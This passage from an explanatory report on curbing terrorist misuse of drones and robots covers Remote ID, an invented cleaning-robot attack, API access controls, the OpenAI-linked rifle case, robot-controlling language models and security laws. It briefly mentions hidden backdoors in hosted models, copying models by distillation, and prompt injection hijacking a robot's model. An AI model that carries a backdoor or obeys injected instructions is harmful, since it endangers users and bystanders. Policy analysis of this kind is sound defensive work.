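In Kansas City, 17 agencies shared one screen, which helped them tell news and delivery drones from unknown ones. Registration and Remote ID help police make the same distinction. Officers can leave a drone alone if its number belongs to a television station, or walk over to the pilot if it belongs to a hobbyist.

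A drone that broadcasts nothing should then stand out, but how much depends on how many harmless pilots comply. Suppose that 1,600 drones approach closed airspace and one of them carries a bomb and sends no signal. If 90% of the harmless drones broadcast properly, the police must find the bomb among about 160 silent drones. If 99% do, there are only about 16. Better compliance among careless pilots therefore makes an attacker easier to find, even though the attacker ignores the rules. The FBI's totals count seizures, so they can't show how close the United States is to either compliance rate.

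This is the most that registration can do against someone determined to stay hidden. The Islamic State built some of its fixed-wing drones from wood or model aircraft, and no shop or register would have had a record of them. An attacker who doesn't mind being caught could also register a drone and appear lawful until the last moment. On 16 June, during the tournament, federal prosecutors unsealed charges against five men over an alleged plot to fly drones with explosives over a sporting event at the White House. A fine for an unregistered drone is unlikely to deter people willing to attempt such an attack.

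### The privacy objection

Many pilots dislike Remote ID because it reveals where they are standing. Unlike a car's number plate, a drone's signal can lead an angry neighbour to the person operating it. Pilots have also objected that the government could use Remote ID to follow their movements without a warrant.

A US appeals court rejected a challenge on these grounds in 2022, in *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*. It held that pilots generally can't expect privacy about their location while flying a drone in the open, and noted that the public can't find out a pilot's name from the signal alone. This is a good reply to the fear of a public list of drone owners, but a weaker one to the fear of confrontation, because a stranger doesn't need a name to walk up to a pilot. Regulators could encrypt the pilot's position so that only police could read it, but many police forces have had trouble using even the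 open signal.

### The cleaning robot from Potsdam

A record of buyers could have helped the police in the 2018 report's invented attack on a German minister. A cleaning robot of the brand used by the finance ministry enters the building's car park at night and joins the ministry's own robots. It cleans alongside them until it recognises the minister, then approaches her and explodes. The manufacturer helps the police trace the robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam, but the buyer paid in cash and the investigation stops there. Conflict Armament Research was likewise unable to trace beyond the shop in Dubai.

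If the shop had checked the buyer's identity and recorded it with the serial number, the police would have had a name. That could have led them to the attacker, or at least to someone who had bought the robot for the attacker, sold it second-hand or had it stolen. The police might also have prevented a second attack, and the prospect of being traced might have deterred a buyer who hoped to escape.

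Checking the buyer's identity would probably not have saved the minister. Shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred of these robots every week, so buying one was not unusual. The buyer could have shown a genuine identity card and left with the robot, and an attacker who expected to be caught wouldn't have cared about being identified. A false card or an innocent middleman would have slowed the investigation.

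Registering robots, an idea Cussins raised, would go further than recording sales, but no jurisdiction appears to keep a general register of cleaning robots or other indoor machines. Driverless cars need the same registration as other vehicles, and some American states require delivery robots on pavements to display an identification number and the owner's contact details. These rules cover machines in public places, where the police or a passer-by might need to find the owner.

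A national register of cleaning robots would be expensive and would add little to a sales record that shops could keep themselves. The ministry knew which robots it owned, so it could more simply have made its lift and utility room admit only those. This would have stopped the robot at the door, whoever had bought it.

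## Controls on the software that makes machines autonomous

The cleaning robot in the Potsdam story needed software to navigate a car park and recognise one woman. An attacker could install such software on a robot they had bought, or break into a robot that already belonged to the ministry. Keeping the software away from attackers would make it harder for them to program their own robots, but it wouldn't stop them from hijacking someone else's. How hard that is depends on how well the manufacturer has secured the robot.

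### Software that was already public

By 2018, free code for vision, navigation and swarming was already in circulation, including autopilot software, which stabilises and steers a drone. Brundage and colleagues offered no way to take it back, and there probably isn't one, because a programmer who deletes the original can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

Researchers can still decide how much of their next project to publish. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described openness as a scale from a vague description of a result, through an outline of the program, to the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The more researchers share, the less skill someone else needs to reproduce the result. It suggested assessing the risks before deciding how much to share. Computer security researchers already do something similar when they demonstrate a flaw without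 publishing a finished tool for exploiting it.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" leaves open whether the time has come for pre-publication risk assessments in AI, and it acknowledges that holding code back also slows harmless research. For drones, holding code back would come late, because the code for flying and navigating is already public.

### How central access works

Under central access, a user sends a request, such as a picture to identify, to the company that holds the model and gets back only the answer.

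The company can forbid harmful uses in its terms, which gives it legal grounds to act against a user who breaks them, and it can cut that user off. It can also limit how fast anyone uses the service. Brundage and colleagues compared this to old proposals for requiring the sender's computer to do a little work for every email, which would have made spam uneconomical. Such limits suit fraud better than physical attacks, because a phishing campaign needs thousands of messages, while one robot crossing a car park might need only a few minutes of the model's time. A hundred robots requesting instructions at once would be more likely to hit the limit.

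The report named two main weaknesses of central access. An attacker can copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model to respond in the same way. The copy has some of the original's abilities, but the company has no control over it. Central access also concentrates power in the companies that provide it. An employee could misuse the model, or a company could hide a "backdoor" in it from its customers. Some people at the Oxford workshop thought that concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, but the report mostly set this aside because its subject was direct misuse.

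"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also asks how well a provider can tell whether a use is malicious, but doesn't answer the question. For robots this may be the hardest problem, because a request to steer around a pillar and stop beside a person doesn't reveal what the robot is carrying.

### The robotic rifle

Central control of access to AI models was publicly tested in January 2025, after an engineer known online as STS 3D built a motorised rifle and connected it to one of OpenAI's models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, a video on Reddit showed the engineer telling the model that they were under attack from the front left and front right. The rifle then quickly aimed and fired at nearby walls. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reported that OpenAI told the engineer to stop and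 withdrew access to its models.

OpenAI could cut off the engineer only because the model was on its own computers, and by then he had already built the device and shown that it worked. In a statement quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the violation. But a video of the rifle was widely shared, and someone planning an attack would not post one. The statement doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's monitoring would have found the rifle without the video.

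The engineer also kept the rifle and its motors after losing access to the model, which had interpreted spoken commands. The engineer could presumably have connected this hardware to another company's model or to one that runs on a home computer.

Until October 2022, OpenAI made developers wait for approval of their applications, according to the history attached to its *Usage policies* (2026). That November it stopped requiring developers to register at all, and it switched to looking for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Advance review might have caught the rifle, if the engineer had described it honestly, but it would also have delayed every harmless developer. DJI made a similar trade-off when it replaced its blocks with warnings.

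### What AI companies forbid

OpenAI's current rules, in effect since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about machines. It bans mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform, and writing targeting software for weapons. This version has applied since 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

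Anthropic also bans tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition, and this ban may matter more for the Potsdam story. An attacker who avoided mentioning a bomb would still break the rules by asking the model to find the minister.

Anthropic also sets conditions for lawful uses in which a robot acts without human approval and could hurt someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. If the machine loses its connection to Anthropic's model, it must stop or stay in a safe state. Any limits on speed or force must come from the machine or a separate controller, so that they still hold when the model makes a mistake. An attacker would ignore these conditions, but a robot that depended on a distant model would still lose its guidance if the company cut off the account or the police jammed the signal. Such a robot needs a radio link,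 and Brundage and colleagues had worried about autonomous machines because they could work without one.

Both companies also forbid customers to train other models on their models' answers without permission, with some exceptions. OpenAI's reason, which is close to the 2018 worry about copying, is that such training "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". OpenAI also requires its approval before another business resells direct access to its models, because a banned user could otherwise regain access through a reseller. These rules help against companies that have something to lose in court, but are much weaker against a group already breaking the law.

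Governments can get different terms. OpenAI may approve particular national security uses, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some governments. The companies therefore have a say in what armies may do with their models. In February 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. That dispute has little to do with terrorists, but it bears on the report's concern about concentrated power, because companies that can refuse terrorists can also refuse governments, and governments can press them to loosen their rules.

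### Language models that control robots

In 2018 a chatbot could not have driven a robot around a building. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models can now do so. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practised five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

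OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Results varied enormously by task. Across 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. But in the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt without disturbing a package. The navigation result matters most here because the robot in the Potsdam story never had to pick anything up. A robot that fails at household chores could still carry something dangerous across a room.

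Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one set of real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model fees. At that speed, a person with a remote control is still the better operator for almost any purpose.

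This could change soon. Playground, which runs a ranking of robot-control systems, found that the leading system had improved as much in five weeks as it used to in five months. If the pace since September lasted another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish only about a quarter. The higher figure deserves some caution because it projects a year of progress from only three months of data.

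Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. Both belong to companies that offer them through central access, so for now the companies with the best robot-control software can also withdraw it. This was much less true of the software an attacker might have wanted in 2018.

### When the model runs on the machine

Central access stops working as a control once an attacker has a good enough model of their own. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer can put conditions in the model's licence, but can't see who is using it or switch it off.

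Open models for robots already run on small computers that fit inside the machine. Le Fil Robotique's *VLA-HWBench* (2026) summarised tests, on two such computers, of 18 open-source models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. On one of the computers, the slowest configuration took 82 times as long to respond as the fastest. Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in response time. The method for generating movements mattered more, and models that planned many movements at once could keep up with a robot. So a developer can't assume that a model is too big to run on a robot.

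Models are also getting smaller. Multiverse Computing cut the size of a robot model by about 60%, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026). The smaller versions ran on an onboard computer where the original had run out of memory, and they scored higher than the original in simulated tasks. Multiverse sells this kind of compression, so it has a reason to choose favorable tests, but the general result is plausible.

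Businesses have some commercial reason to run a robot's AI elsewhere. Potts (2026), in *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?*, described Microsoft research in which moving the computation off the robot improved its success at tasks. If most businesses did this, robots might usually ship without a capable model inside. That would hinder attackers only a little, because they could run the model on any computer the robot can reach, including their own.

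Brundage and colleagues asked whether the technological gap was large enough to stop people without access from developing the same ability themselves. Central access is probably best seen as a delay that lasts as long as this gap. A year's delay could still be valuable if the police and building owners used it to prepare. The gap is already narrow or gone for navigation, but there may still be time to control access to software that lets a robot open doors, handle tools and adapt when something goes wrong.

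One of the report's less discussed ideas is for companies to run a robot's model on a specially designed chip, which could prevent anyone from copying the model or restrict what it may do. According to the report, secure chips cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and its authors knew of none developed specifically for AI. Such a chip would also protect only models that their developers had not published.

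### Keeping attackers out of other people's machines

An attacker who hijacks a robot also gets its software. The 2018 report gave the example of hackers who had stopped a Jeep on a busy highway and later found a way to control its steering. Researchers have since found serious security flaws in several commercial robots. The report proposed minimum standards against hacking and tampering, and said the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was exploring such rules.

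The FTC does not appear to have issued a general security rule for drones or robots. Instead, it has taken individual companies to court over poor security. In 2019, for example, the router and camera maker D-Link settled such a case by agreeing to run a software security programme. These cases can punish a careless firm, but usually only after its product has been on sale for years.

Since 29 April 2024, British law has barred makers of connected consumer products from shipping them with a universal default password. Makers must also tell people where to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. However, manufacturers may choose a short update period. A cleaning robot sold only to businesses would generally fall outside the law, so the law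 might not have protected the robots in the ministry's utility room.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers most products with software that connect to a device or network, including those for businesses. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also design new products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Robots already on the market by then are mostly exempt from the design rules but not from the reporting duty. The act also largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so it will have little effect on free autopilots.

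These laws are mainly meant to stop outsiders, and they should make the ministry's robots harder to break into. Tamper resistance, however, requires the manufacturer to protect the machine against its own owner. The British and European rules are not aimed at someone who buys a drone and removes its limits. Preventing tampering can also conflict with keeping outsiders out, since owners and independent researchers often need to open up a product to find its flaws.

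Connecting a language model to a robot also gives outsiders another way to control the robot. Anthropic warns users to consider "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. Brundage and colleagues anticipated a related problem, inputs designed to fool image recognition. Anthropic's requirement for a separate controller is a sensible precaution. A robot that physically can't exceed walking pace will stay slow no matter who gives the orders, although the limit wouldn't stop it from walking to the wrong place.

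### Have autonomous attacks arrived?

Drones vary in autonomy. Some fly themselves to coordinates a person entered before take-off. Others keep following a target a pilot has picked, even after the radio link fails. The Potsdam robot had the harder task of searching for its victim and identifying her without human help.

In 2021 the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute published *Algorithms and Terrorism*. The study found no clear evidence that terrorist groups were using AI directly, but warned that they might well start.

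By early 2025 most terrorist groups were still using drones much as the Islamic State had between 2015 and 2017, for scouting, filming and dropping small bombs. Al-Shabaab watched security forces with commercial drones in Somalia and Kenya. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones with explosives to knock out cameras and observation towers on the Gaza border. The main exception was the Houthis in Yemen, who have attacked airports and oil facilities with long-range drones. Such drones generally fly to a fixed place and don't look for a person. Lone attackers have also managed without autonomy. In 2019, a man in the United States used a DJI drone to drop home-made bombs on his ex-girlfriend's house.

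As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed attack in which a non-state group's machine chose its own target. Investigators might miss one, because a drone's wreckage may not reveal whether a person or a program picked the target. Even so, the report's five-year forecast ended in 2023, and its prediction of autonomous attacks seems to have been too early for these groups. Central access can't explain much of the lack of such attacks, because the attackers used piloted drones that didn't need a company's model.

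The war in Ukraine is the best reason to expect a change. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones smuggled into Russia by truck to damage or destroy dozens of aircraft at military airbases. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and in some cases software guided them for the last part of the flight. Anyone could buy or download hardware and software of this kind, so no AI company could have prevented the operation by closing an account. But Ukraine is a state with an intelligence service and a supply of explosives. A terrorist group would find an operation on that scale very difficult, though it might manage a smaller one.

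Armies in Ukraine also needed autonomy in a way that most terrorists do not. Both sides constantly jam radio signals, so a drone that can finish its flight without a pilot is worth the extra cost. An attacker flying a drone over an unguarded street faces no jamming and can steer it by hand. If more cities use jammers to protect events, manual control will become less reliable, and attackers will have more reason to use the target-following software that the war has helped to develop.
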